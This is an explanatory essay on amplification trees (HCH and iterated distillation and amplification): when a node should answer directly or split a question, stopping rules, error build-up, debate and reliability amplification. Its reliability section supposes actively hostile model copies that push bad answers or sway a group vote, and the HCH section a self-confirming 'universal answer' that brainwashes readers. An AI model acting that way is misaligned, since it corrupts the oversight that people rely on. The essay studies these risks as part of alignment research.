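# When a node in an amplification tree should answer directly and when it should split the question further

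## What is a node in an amplification tree, and why must it sometimes answer directly?

Amplification is a method for getting better answers from a human or an AI model by letting it consult several copies of a model on parts of the question. Whoever holds the hard question writes smaller questions that would help, gives each one to a copy, and works out an answer from the replies. The copies may do the same with their own questions, so the work forms a tree. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot do, or even judge, unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) mentions economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. No single person can demonstrate the right behaviour in these tasks, or understand enough of the situation to evaluate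 a system's work. A person may still be able to break such a task into parts and combine the results, and amplification uses that ability to produce its training signal.

Each copy in the tree either answers its question directly or splits it further, and the rule it uses to choose is called a stopping rule. Some copies must answer directly, because otherwise no answers would come back up the tree. But if every copy answered immediately, there would be no tree, and the result would be only as good as one copy's unaided effort.

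The idealised form of amplification is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano first described it in 2016 and reposted the description as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano offered this as the most precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but added that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, because it needs endless copies of Hugh and, as a commenter named Rafael Harth pointed out, time would have to stop for each Hugh while the copies below him work.

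Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, is a training scheme that aims at the same target in steps. An introductory post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. A human overseer trains a first model to do an assistant's job roughly as the overseer would. In the amplification step, the overseer runs many copies of that model at once, each on a separate task, such as scheduling the client's team meetings, choosing lunch or balancing the client's budget. The human and the copies together make better decisions than either would alone, but the process is slow and somewhat expensive. In the distillation step, a second model is trained to reproduce those decisions. This distilled model does in one call what the larger system did in many, and it replaces the first model as the overseer's helper.

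Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, connects amplification to HCH. He writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to the model M. If training always pushes M to imitate Amp(M), it can converge only when M = Amp(M), and such a model is HCH. Reaching HCH exactly would require unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

### One multiplication, split to the bottom

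A sum from school arithmetic is enough to show all the parts of such a tree. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, imagine a neural network that already knows how to add. It can also multiply two single digits, and it can multiply any number by 10. Every other multiplication it has to split. They use 384 × 19 as an illustration, which they did not run, and draw its first two levels. Carried on by the same rules, the tree comes out like this:

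- 384 × 19 = 7,296
  - 300 × 19 = 5,700
    - 300 × 10 = 3,000 (leaf)
    - 300 × 9 = 2,700
      - 3 × 9 = 27 (leaf)
      - 27 × 10 = 270 (leaf)
      - 270 × 10 = 2,700 (leaf)
  - 84 × 19 = 1,596
    - 80 × 19 = 1,520
      - 80 × 10 = 800 (leaf)
      - 80 × 9 = 720
        - 8 × 9 = 72 (leaf)
        - 72 × 10 = 720 (leaf)
    - 4 × 19 = 76
      - 4 × 10 = 40 (leaf)
      - 4 × 9 = 36 (leaf)

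Each line is a node, which is one call to a human or a model that receives one question and returns one answer. Seven of the sixteen nodes split (many writers say "decompose"), which means that they replace their question with subquestions, have those answered, and combine the results. The other nine, called leaves, answer directly without asking any subquestions. The depth of a node is the number of splits between it and the original question, so 300 × 19 is at depth 1 and 8 × 9 is at depth 4. The branching factor is the number of subquestions a node asks when it splits, which is two for every split in this tree except 300 × 9, where it is three.

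In the combining step, a node turns its subanswers into its own answer. The top node does this by adding 5,700 and 1,596. The node for 300 × 9 instead asks for 3 × 9, then 27 × 10, then 270 × 10, and passes the last answer up. It has to ask in that order because each question after the first uses the previous answer. The copy that works on 8 × 9 receives only that question, not the original 384 × 19.

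Where the leaves lie depends on who is answering. A person who can do 300 × 9 and 80 × 9 mentally would answer those directly, which would shrink the tree from sixteen nodes to eleven. Someone good at mental arithmetic might answer 384 × 19 outright, using only one node but with a greater risk of error. All three trees are valid ways to calculate the product.

They differ in how much work they take, and larger questions take more. Each digit of one number has to be multiplied by each digit of the other, so 384 × 19 contains six digit pairs and 79,332 × 2,927, another example from the same document, contains twenty. That growth is still mild, but Evans and colleagues warn that recursive splitting can in general require a number of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, because each level multiplies the nodes of the level above. In the comments under Christiano's post,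 the user cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. Christiano guessed something like getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass around pointers to large pieces of data, though he said most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years, of thought.

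### Task levels and the base case

A recursive program works in a similar way, solving a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it. To compute the factorial of 5 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), it computes the factorial of 4 and multiplies by 5. To get the factorial of 4, it computes the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 1, which it answers directly. The rule for reducing a problem to a smaller one is called the recursive step, and a problem the program answers directly is called a base case. Without a base case, the program keeps calling itself until the computer runs out of memory.

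Evans and colleagues set up IDA the same way. They sort tasks into levels T0 to Tn, each harder for humans than the one before. The training data contain solutions only for T0 tasks, plus human demonstrations of how to split a task into finitely many tasks at the level below and combine their solutions. The model learns its base case from the T0 solutions and its recursive step from the demonstrations.

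Training then moves the base case upward. At first the model can answer only T0 tasks directly, so it solves a T1 task by splitting it once. It trains on these solutions until it can answer T1 tasks in a single call. T1 tasks then serve as the leaves for T2, and later T2 tasks serve as the leaves for T3. Nobody ever has to run the full tree from Tn down to T0, which Evans and colleagues count as a key property of the scheme, because the full tree may be far too large to run. If all went well, the model would eventually answer 384 × 19 directly.

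Christiano and colleagues tested a version of amplification on small algorithmic problems. In their version, the model learns to answer questions at the lowest level of the tree without a separate set of solved examples. It starts by answering at random, so at first it can't help the expert. But the expert can answer some questions alone. The model learns to copy those answers, and the expert can then use its help on slightly harder questions.

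Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme rests on two assumptions. The first, which they call strong, is that people can split every task at level n into tasks at level n − 1. The second is that the model can learn to compute in one call what the tree computes. They expect problems with the second even in the toy case, because a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, and no model can in general compress an exponentially large tree into a single step. Some questions will therefore stay out of reach of a direct answer however long the training runs, and the document proposes letting the system choose between the fast model and the slow amplified one.

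The levels are also harder to apply to ordinary questions. Anyone can read the level of a multiplication off its digits. Christiano and colleagues give the more realistic question of what the largest risks are in implementing a hundred-page design. Its wording doesn't show whether it belongs to T2 or T9, so the node has to estimate the level.

### How the recursion ends

HCH has no task levels, and its definition does not mention a base case. Richard Kennaway raised this in a comment on Christiano's post. He wrote that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect simulation of Hugh must do so too, and so must the simulation it consults. If the real Hugh does not ask, the machine is never used. If the chain does end at the nth copy, that copy did something the copy before it did not, although both simulate the same man. And if the copies in between only relay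 the last one's answer, Hugh gains nothing over having the first copy answer directly.

Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower that never does any work. But Hugh can instead answer the questions he is able to and split those that are too complicated, with a separate consultation for each part. All the copies follow this same policy, but they act differently because they receive different questions, just as the network above splits 80 × 9 and answers 8 × 9.

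Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. The first Hugh cannot prove it but sees that he could with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The Hugh asked to prove A is also stuck, and asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The Hugh asked to prove Aa sees a proof and writes it down, and answers start to pass back up the tree. A copy may also report that it made no progress. The method is wasteful because copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing of each other's work.

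Two questions may also depend on each other, in which case answering what one can and splitting the rest may never end. Vaniver suggests that Hugh send along a number showing how far the question has been subdivided, or even the whole chain of questions so far, so that a copy can notice when A has led to B, B to C, and C back to A.

Such loops can arise even when every split looks sensible. Evans and colleagues describe a rule for finding the shortest route from s to t in a network: for every point x next to t, find the shortest distance from s to x, add the length of the link from x to t, and take the smallest total. Used to split questions, this rule can run forever. If links run both ways between x and t, finding the distance to t requires the distance to x, which requires the distance to t again. To prevent this, we can ask for the shortest route of at most k links and lower k by one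 with each split. At k = 0 the question needs no further split, because either s and t are the same point or there is no such route.

In his reply, Kennaway gave the general condition that Hugh should ask the machine only about questions that are "smaller" than his own "in some well-ordered sense". Whole numbers have such an order, because anyone who keeps stepping down from 384 must stop after at most 384 steps. Positive fractions ordered by size don't, because one can halve forever. Recursion that always moves down an order with no endless descent is called well-founded, and it always ends if each node asks only finitely many subquestions. The measure of size need not be the obvious one. In the multiplication tree, the numbers don't always shrink, since 270 × 10 is as large a product as 300 × 9, but the count of non-zero digits works as a measure. It starts at five and falls with every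 split that leaves something still to be split. Once it reaches two, only base cases remain below.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a proof about the computing power of HCH, describes a strategy in which the copies jointly work out what a simple computer would do over a very long run. A counter, i, tracks the number of steps. To learn the computer's state after i steps, a copy asks about its state after i − 1 steps and about the symbols on the neighbouring cells of its memory tape at that moment. When the counter reaches 0, the copy gives the starting state and asks nothing. The recursion always ends, but the counter may have to start at a number exponential in the length of the original problem, so the tree can still be too large to run in practice.

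Kennaway still doubted that the machine, even with smaller and smaller subquestions, yields anything but the answer Hugh would have reached alone, though perhaps sooner. In a sense this is right if Hugh alone has unlimited time and forgets nothing, but he has limited time and does forget. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit Ought, describes a tree in which each worker has fifteen minutes and the total number of calls is fixed. HCH is the limit when that number has no bound. Under these conditions, the tree can produce an answer that no single worker would live long enough to finish.

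### When the chain of questions never ends

Besides causing delay, an endless chain can leave a question with several valid answers or none, because HCH is defined in terms of itself. If A(Q) is the machine's answer to question Q, the definition requires A(Q) to be what Hugh says about Q when he can look up A for any question he likes. If Hugh responds to Q by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, the requirement becomes A(Q) = A(Q), which both "yes" and "no" satisfy. If he gives the opposite of the reply, no answer satisfies the requirement.

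The user cousin_it raised a more sinister case. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again. That answer would confirm itself at every level and so would satisfy HCH's definition. He asked whether a real system, which could only approximate HCH, would arrive at the right solution. Christiano conceded that if the queries are not well-founded, HCH has a whole class of solutions, even when the human is fully specified. Where a bad solution exists, he said, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not count on a training method to find the good one on its own.

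Well-founded recursion removes the ambiguity if Hugh always responds the same way when he sees the same things. The smallest questions lead to no subquestions, so Hugh alone determines their answers. Those answers fix the answers to the next smallest questions, and so on up to the top. A universal answer can no longer persist only because nodes receive it from other nodes; some node has to produce it first, from ordinary inputs. The leaves thus determine the answers in the whole tree, but those answers may still be false, since a false answer at a leaf is as well defined as a correct one.

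The same problem arises in language models that call themselves. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Srebro and Li describe a model that can open a fresh context for a subtask, solve it there, and return only the answer. They define the output as undefined if a recursive call never returns, and they cap the number of iterations in their experiments. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the copy of the model that receives a subproblem may solve it directly or make further calls. According to *Recursive Language Models* (2025), current models with this ability tend to probe a task before splitting it.

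A node must answer directly when it reaches a base case, but most nodes could do so sooner. A rule for when to stop has to weigh the quality of the final answer against the number of calls and the errors that accumulate as answers pass up the tree. Researchers have proposed or tested rules that compare a node's confidence with a threshold, estimate how hard the question is, or cap the depth of the tree. It also matters who answers at the bottom of the tree, and a system may learn for itself when to stop.

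## When does splitting a question beat answering it?

Splitting a question replaces the single risk of answering it wrongly with several. The node has to choose subquestions whose answers would settle the original, get correct answers to them, and combine those answers correctly. Each subquestion should be easier than the original, and whether splitting beats answering directly depends on how much easier.

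### The comparison at one node

Let a be the chance that a direct answer is right. Suppose that the node could instead ask b subquestions, and that each subanswer is right with chance s. Let c be the chance that the node does its own part correctly, which means choosing sound subquestions and combining right subanswers into a right answer. If the node needs every subanswer, and errors in one are independent of errors in the others, then all b subanswers are right with chance s^b (s multiplied by itself b times). The final answer is then right with chance c·s^b, and splitting gives the better answer when

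c·s^b > a

Since s^b is at most 1, this can hold only if c is greater than a. A node that is right 70% of the time on its own gains nothing from splitting if it makes a mistake in splitting or combining 30% of the time, even if its helpers are always right.

With a = 0.70, b = 3 and c = 0.95, splitting gives 0.95 × 0.95³ = 0.81 if each subanswer is right 95% of the time, which beats the direct answer. If each is right only 88% of the time, splitting gives 0.95 × 0.88³ = 0.65, and the node should answer directly, even though each subquestion is much easier than the original. Splitting breaks even when s is the cube root of 0.70/0.95, or 0.903. The error rate therefore has to fall from 30% on the whole question to under 10% on each part for splitting to win.

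Splitting is less likely to beat answering directly as the number of parts grows. With s fixed at 0.95, five subquestions give 0.74 and six give just under 0.70, so the sixth removes the gain. A finer split helps only if it also makes each part easier.

The assumption of independent errors is often wrong, since copies of one model share blind spots. In this formula, shared errors help when the node needs every subanswer, because errors that occur together spoil fewer attempts than errors that are spread out. In the extreme case, three subanswers at 0.88 are either all right or all wrong, and splitting gives 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84 instead of 0.65.

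The formula also underestimates splitting when a node can notice a bad subanswer and correct for it. Let r be the chance that the node reaches the right answer although at least one subanswer is wrong. The chance that splitting gives the right answer is then c·s^b + r·(1 − s^b). At s = 0.88, an r of 0.2 raises this chance from 0.65 to 0.71, which is enough to make splitting the better choice. But this chance is a weighted average of c and r, so splitting can beat answering directly only if c or r exceeds a. It will rarely be r, because a node whose subanswers have failed is more or less back to answering alone.

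Splitting also costs more. A direct answer takes one call. Splitting in three takes five: one to write the subquestions, three to answer them and one to combine the results. At s = 0.95, the four extra calls buy a gain of 0.11, so they are worth paying for only while a call costs less than about 0.029 of the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth $10, the limit is about 29 cents a call. More generally, let k be the price of a call as a fraction of that value. A single split adds b + 1 calls, and it pays when

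c·s^b − a > (b + 1)·k

At k = 0.01, the break-even value of s in the example rises from 0.903 to 0.920.

The node could also use the same five calls to ask the original question five times and take the majority answer. If the attempts erred independently, the chance that at least three of the five were right would be 0.84, slightly better than the 0.81 from splitting. The real chance is lower because a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. Even so, a fair test should compare splitting with repeated direct answers that use the same number of calls.

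### An experiment with long lists

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) made roughly this comparison in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. They tell a language model that it manages a fixed number of workers and must delegate the problem to them. The model either lists subproblems or replies "This is a unit problem", meaning a base case, which it then solves directly in another call. Each subproblem goes through the same procedure, and a further call then merges the solutions.

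A worker receives only its own subproblem, so the text must contain all the data it needs. One subproblem can also use the answer to another. In one example in the prompt, the question is whom the brother of the Sultan of Brunei married. The model first generates a question about who the Sultan is, then inserts the answer into a question about his brother, and that answer into a question about the marriage.

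The requirement derived above is the paper's Theorem 1: splitting can beat a direct answer only if c, the success rate of decomposing times the success rate of merging, exceeds the success rate of solving the problem directly. This is because the accuracy of the whole method equals c times the accuracies on the subproblems, none of which can be above 1.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also expected to find what they call a transition point. On easy problems the direct answer is nearly always right, so splitting can only add chances for error. As problems of the same type get longer, direct answers become less accurate, and beyond some length splitting should do better.

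The tests used Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 and which is far weaker than current models. The main task was to take the letter at a given position, such as the third, from every word in a list and join the letters. The lists had between 5 and 90 words, with 100 lists for each length. Splitting was compared with chain of thought with self-consistency, in which the model reasons step by step many times and then picks the most consistent answer. When the prompt contained only general examples from other tasks, splitting began to do better somewhere between 10 and 20 words. In a second task, the model had to replace each word by its length and reverse the order, and splitting began to do better between 5 and 7 words.

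The letter task with general examples gave these results:

| Words in list | Unit problems solved correctly | Merges done correctly | Final answers correct | Hours, splitting | Hours, repeated chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 3.93 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.83 | 6.38 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 3.48 | 15.03 |
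| 70 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 5.32 | 15.09 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 5.77 | 21.30 |

The two shortest list lengths, 5 and 10 words, allow a rough check of the one-node formula. At these lengths the method made four calls per list, which fits one split into two halves, two direct answers and one merge. Decomposition never failed in this setting, so c is the success rate of merging. The formula predicts 0.96 × 0.97² = 0.90 for 5 words and 0.99 × 0.93² = 0.86 for 10. The measured values were 0.93 and 0.85.

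The call counts also suggest a weakness in the stopping rule. A list of 5 words would have needed only two calls if the model had declared it a unit problem, so the model apparently split even the shortest lists, on which splitting brought no advantage over the rival. The model only has to judge whether a problem is "simple enough to be solved by a single worker", with a few examples as a guide, and not whether a split would improve its chances. When the examples came from the letter task itself, they showed a list of five names left whole and a list of seven split. Splitting then did not overtake another rival, least-to-most prompting, which builds the answer up from smaller pieces in one chain, until the lists were somewhere between 20 and 50 words long. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues leave a better test for unit problems to future work.

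The exact crossing points are somewhat uncertain because computing effort was only loosely matched. The paper measures effort as the text the model reads plus three times the text it writes. By that measure, with general examples, the repeated chain of thought used more effort than splitting at every length, from about 1.6 times as much at 70 words to 4.9 times at 10. With equal effort, splitting might have overtaken it on shorter lists. On the other hand, the paper acknowledges that a single chain of thought would have been faster than the repeated version in the table.

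Splitting can beat answering directly and still give poor answers. At 50 words, it had already overtaken direct answering but got only 42% of the lists right. The task is also unusually well suited to splitting, because it is obvious how to cut a list in half. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues concede that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, have no such obvious division.

### Looking only one level down

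The inequality compares a direct answer with a single split whose parts are all answered directly. A node that relies on it may answer directly when it should split, because the comparison leaves out the option of splitting the parts further.

Suppose every split produces two subquestions and c = 0.98. A direct answer is right with chance 0.50 for the root (the original question), 0.70 for its children and 0.98 for its grandchildren. If the root splits and its children answer directly, the root's answer is right with chance 0.98 × 0.70² = 0.48. That is below 0.50, so a root that considers only one level of splitting answers directly. But if each child splits as well, its answer is right with chance 0.98 × 0.98² = 0.94, and the root's answer is right with chance 0.98 × 0.94² = 0.87.

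This tree takes ten calls instead of one. The gain of 0.37 justifies the nine extra calls if each call costs less than about 0.041 of the value of a right answer. Two levels of splitting gain more per extra call than the successful single split in the earlier example, although the first level alone does harm.

To decide correctly, a node would have to work from the bottom up. If we ignore the resources that calls use, a question's best achievable chance of a correct answer is the larger of its direct accuracy and c times the product of its subquestions' best achievable chances. The one-level rule uses each child's direct accuracy in place of its best achievable chance, so it underestimates any child that should split.

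The same slip affects a second theorem in the paper by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues. Under this theorem, splitting can beat answering directly only if every subproblem is easier to answer directly than the original problem. This is right for subproblems that are answered directly. For subproblems that are split again, the proof assumes that splitting them does not help, which is the point in question. If the children's direct accuracy in the example is lowered from 0.70 to 0.45, making them harder than the root, the tree still gives 0.87 because the children never answer directly.

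### The value of a computation

At every turn, chess and Othello programs face a similar choice between making the move that looks best now and searching further for a better one. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed treating each step of the search as a decision like any other, weighing its benefit against the resources it uses. The benefit comes only from the chance of ending up with a better move. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, points out that, as a result, examining a position is worth nothing if no result could change which move looks best. By the same logic, a node should not ask a subquestion if no reply could change its final answer.

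The theory calls the net benefit the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. The system should stop and act when no available computation has positive value. For a node, the computation is a split, so the node should answer directly when no split has positive value.

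This is hard to calculate because "continuing in the best possible way" covers every later decision as well. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each step as if it were the last, the same shortcut as looking one level down in a tree. They showed that this shortcut is "untenable in general", but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, and it examined far fewer of them. Russell described a refined version that won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but the 60-to-1 difference in positions examined suggests that a short-sighted rule can work well when its mistakes are rare.

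*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) examines when such a rule goes wrong. In its model, a decision-maker chooses among several options of uncertain value and can simulate any of them, but loses a fixed amount of utility for each simulation. The paper proves that whenever another simulation is worthwhile under the short-sighted rule, it is also worthwhile under the best possible rule, so the short-sighted rule can err only by stopping too early. The same reasoning applies to splitting. Looking further ahead adds options and removes none, so a split that is worthwhile when its parts are answered directly is also worthwhile when they may be split further. A node can therefore trust a one-level comparison that favours splitting, but should check one that favours stopping.

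They also prove that stopping is right if the short-sighted rule would still give "stop" in every situation that could follow. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a text on the mathematics of when to stop, gives a similar result, that looking one stage ahead is the best possible rule for problems with this kind of regularity. The two-level tree above lacks this regularity because the one-level rule gives "stop" at the root but "split" at each child, where splitting raises the chance from 0.70 to 0.94.

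A node can look further down without examining the whole tree. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of simulations but only of one option at a time. In tests with 25 options, it clearly did better than the short-sighted rule, which soon stopped because no single simulation could change the choice. A similar approach works in the two-level example, where considering a further split of just one child gives the root 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.70 = 0.65, already more than 0.50. The blinkered rule's guarantees don't carry over, though, because they require each simulation to bear on only one option, whereas all the subanswers of a split feed into the same answer.

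Hay and colleagues show that under the best rule, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. The limit is tighter for a node that splits and cannot repair bad subanswers. Work further down cannot raise the value of its answer above c, so the gain is at most c − a, and splitting is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than (c − a)/k extra calls. With a = 0.70, c = 0.95 and k = 0.01, that limit is 25 extra calls for the whole tree below the node.

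The quantity k can measure lost opportunities instead of money. Hay and colleagues added a stopping threshold to a Go program and let it save unused simulations for later moves, so each simulation it ran gave up whatever that simulation could have achieved later in the game. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, the program won 64% of its games against the standard version. Stopping early helped less when the budget was very small or very large. In a tree with a fixed total of calls, a node should likewise weigh a split against what the same calls could do elsewhere.

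The theory does not supply a ready-made rule for every node. Hay and colleagues used their rule only at the top of the Go program's search tree and left the positions further down to an older method, because results there matter only if they affect the choice at the top. Every calculation so far has also treated a, s and c as known, but a real node has to estimate them, perhaps from its own stated confidence, before it has seen any subquestions.

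### What if people and models are bad at splitting?

Some critics of HCH think c will be low for the questions that matter. They point to large organisations, which delegate work to people who mostly want to help but often get it wrong. On this view, good ways of dividing a problem are rare and new ones are hard to invent. A manager may describe a task at length and still have staff solve a slightly different one. He may also lack the background to tell which of their reports are sound.

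All of these failures lower c, which makes the objection serious. More helpers, better helpers and deeper trees improve s, but they can't compensate when c is below a. If the root sends out the wrong question, the helpers below it can't correct it.

Defenders of HCH reply that an ideal tree could devote nearly all its effort to avoiding such mistakes. The root could pass the question unchanged to many groups, have them try different approaches, and ask others to criticise the results. Copies could check with the node above them when a question seemed ambiguous. This might well raise c, at least if the person at the top thinks of doing it and can judge the outcome. But it multiplies the number of calls, and the cost version of the inequality applies to any system that people actually run.

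In IDA, splitting has to help only somewhat in each round of training, because each round splits tasks only into what Evans and colleagues call "slightly easier" ones. Suppose that c is a mediocre 0.80, and that the model directly answers 70% of the tasks at some level correctly and 97% at the level below. Splitting a task into three subquestions then gives 0.80 × 0.97³ = 0.73, a small gain over 0.70 that the model can train on.

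The gain has to remain after distillation, which will probably be imperfect. Evans and colleagues note that training a model on its own answers is generally harder than training it on correct ones. If the model loses three points during distillation, the round produces no improvement.

A more lasting difficulty is that c limits how accurate the model can become. As training raises a, the condition that c must exceed a becomes harder to meet. If c stays at 0.80, training on answers produced by splitting can't raise the model's accuracy above 80% unless the combining step repairs errors. Modest skill at splitting is therefore enough to start the process but not to make the final answers reliable. For that, the model would have to get better at splitting as it gets better at answering.

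That may be possible, since the model in IDA learns to split as well as to answer, but existing tests provide little evidence. Evans and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues' model performed almost as well as one trained on correct solutions, but a known algorithm supplied the splits in that test. Evans and colleagues doubt that the way people usually solve mathematics problems in ordinary language would yield the most useful splits, and propose finding out which kinds of split help most and training human experts to produce them.

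## How do errors build up through the tree?

A full tree can contain hundreds of answers, compared with a few in a single split, so even rare errors start to matter. Suppose that every split asks three subquestions, that each node makes an error in its own part 1% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a tree of N nodes has no errors is then 0.99^N. The chance of at least one error is 12% at depth 2, where the tree has 13 nodes, and 70% at depth 4, where it has 121.

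| Depth | Nodes | Chance of at least one error | Error rate per node that would hold this chance at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 13 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 40 | 33% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 121 | 70% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 364 | 97% | 0.036% |

With three subquestions per split, each further level roughly triples the number of nodes, so each node's error rate must fall to about a third to keep the risk the same. Depth raises the risk only by adding nodes. With two subquestions per split, a tree of depth 4 has 31 nodes and a 27% chance of an error.

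The letter task in the previous section shows the same growth at higher error rates. Each step succeeded more than 90% of the time, but only 42% of the 50-word lists came out right. At the measured rates, a tree with just six unit problems and five merges would get every step right about that often.

### Which errors reach the root

These figures count errors anywhere in the tree. Whether an error reaches the root depends on the combining steps above it. In the multiplication tree for 384 × 19, suppose the leaf for 8 × 9 gives 74 instead of 72. The nodes above it then give 740, 1,540 and 1,616, and the root answers 7,316 instead of 7,296. Addition passes every error up, and the multiplication by 10 made this one ten times larger.

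Whether a wrong yes/no answer affects the root depends on how the nodes above it combine their answers. Suppose a node asks whether each part of a design is safe and answers "yes" only if every part is. If all the parts are safe, one false alarm anywhere below is enough to flip the answer at the root. But if a node puts the same question to three copies and takes the majority answer, a single wrong reply doesn't change the result.

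Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) quantify this tolerance in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In debate, one AI system defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and a second system picks a subclaim to challenge. This repeats until the dispute is small enough for a human to judge. If the main claim is false, some subclaims must be false too, and the "sensitivity" of a split measures how hard they are to find. At a sensitivity of 4, a well-chosen random pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false subclaim.

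A claim that needs all of its n subclaims has sensitivity n, because a single false subclaim makes it false, and that subclaim could be any of the n. Suppose instead that the claim needs only a majority, and the first system asserts that two thirds of the subclaims are true. If most are actually false, at least a sixth of all the subclaims must be false but called true. That is at least a quarter of those the system called true, so the sensitivity is 4 however long the list is. But if the system asserts only 50 of 99 subclaims, one false one is enough to overturn the result, and the sensitivity is 50.

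Sensitivities multiply from level to level. A tree of depth 4 that splits in three and needs every answer has a sensitivity of 3⁴ = 81, which is also its number of leaves. If each node instead takes the majority of three replies that all agree, the sensitivity is 1.5 per level and about 5 for the whole tree. The number of checks needed to find an error grows in proportion to the sensitivity. Li and colleagues prove that a checker that can only query human judgments cannot avoid this growth. Under their rules, a debater who offers too sensitive a split loses at once. A stopping rule for amplification could use the same test and have a node answer directly when the only split it can find needs many subanswers to be right.

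Workers can also keep errors from spreading by reading the answers they receive carefully. Ought points out that a wrong answer from the middle of the tree does damage when the workers who use it are not careful enough, and that flaws also spread when a worker fails to say how far others can rely on her results. It suggests keeping finished answers open to revision, so that a later correction can reach every answer that depends on it. None of this helps if the worker at the root makes a mistake in the final answer, because nobody above her can catch it.

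### Reliability amplification

Christiano warned in 2016 that amplification, which he called capability amplification in this context, makes a system less reliable if it is done naively. If a node consults ten copies that each fail 1% of the time, and any one failure spoils the result, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. If the failure rate grew tenfold like this in every round of training, a model that started with one failure in a million would fail almost every time after about six rounds.

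He therefore proposed alternating it with reliability amplification, which turns a copy that usually works into a group that fails much less often. In his model, a copy that fails is actively hostile, which happens with probability ε, and a copy is trustworthy with probability 1 − ε. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group adopts the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

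The scheme fails if two or more of the three copies are hostile, which has a chance of about 3ε². The chance that exactly one is hostile is about 3ε, and the outcome then depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal. If they can't, the hostile proposal wins a third of the time and the failure rate is back at ε. If they always can, the failure rate falls to about 3ε².

At ε = 1%, a majority vote among three copies would lower the error rate at each node to 0.03%, for three times the calls. In the tree of 121 nodes, it would cut the chance of any error from 70% to 3.5%, using 363 calls if the three copies at each node agree on the subquestions and share the replies. If each copy splits the question in its own way and has its own helpers, also in groups of three, the tree needs 22,143 calls.

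Christiano thought the failure rate was more likely to fall by a constant factor than to drop all the way to order ε². For example, if the two sound copies let a hostile proposal through one time in ten, the rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

He also saw difficulties that ordinary redundant computing doesn't have. Open questions can have many good answers, so sound copies may still disagree. Suppose each copy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other, the bad answer may not stand out, and the failure rate stays at 1%. A hostile copy that is much cleverer than the others could also sway the vote. Arguing also takes time away from working on the question.

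Even so, alternating the two steps can work. If the vote turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε² and a tree of 121 nodes then multiplies that rate by 121, the result is 363ε². This is lower than ε whenever ε is below 1/363, or about 0.28%. Above that, as with the 1% copies, the tree is less reliable than a single copy.

When the vote only divides the failure rate by a constant, Christiano's condition is

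Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

A capability step adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a reliability step lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. The left side is the capability that splitting gains per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability that voting loses per unit of reliability restored. Suppose a capability step adds 3 to capability and makes failures ten times as common. If a reliability step reverses that increase in failures and lowers capability by 2, each pair of steps gains 1. If it still lowers capability by 2 but only divides the failure rate by √10, about 3.2, the system needs two reliability steps for each capability step, so it loses 4 for every 3 it gains and gets weaker with every round. Christiano considered it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure meets the condition.

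### When the vote itself makes mistakes

The estimate of 3ε² assumes that whoever counts the votes never errs. In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann studied the case in which every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, describe his model, a circuit of gates that each take three yes/no inputs and output the majority. A gate also flips its output by mistake with chance g. If each input is wrong with chance p, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with chance 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the inputs mislead a gate that works, or if the gate flips a correct majority:

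output error = g + (1 − 2g)(3p² − 2p³)

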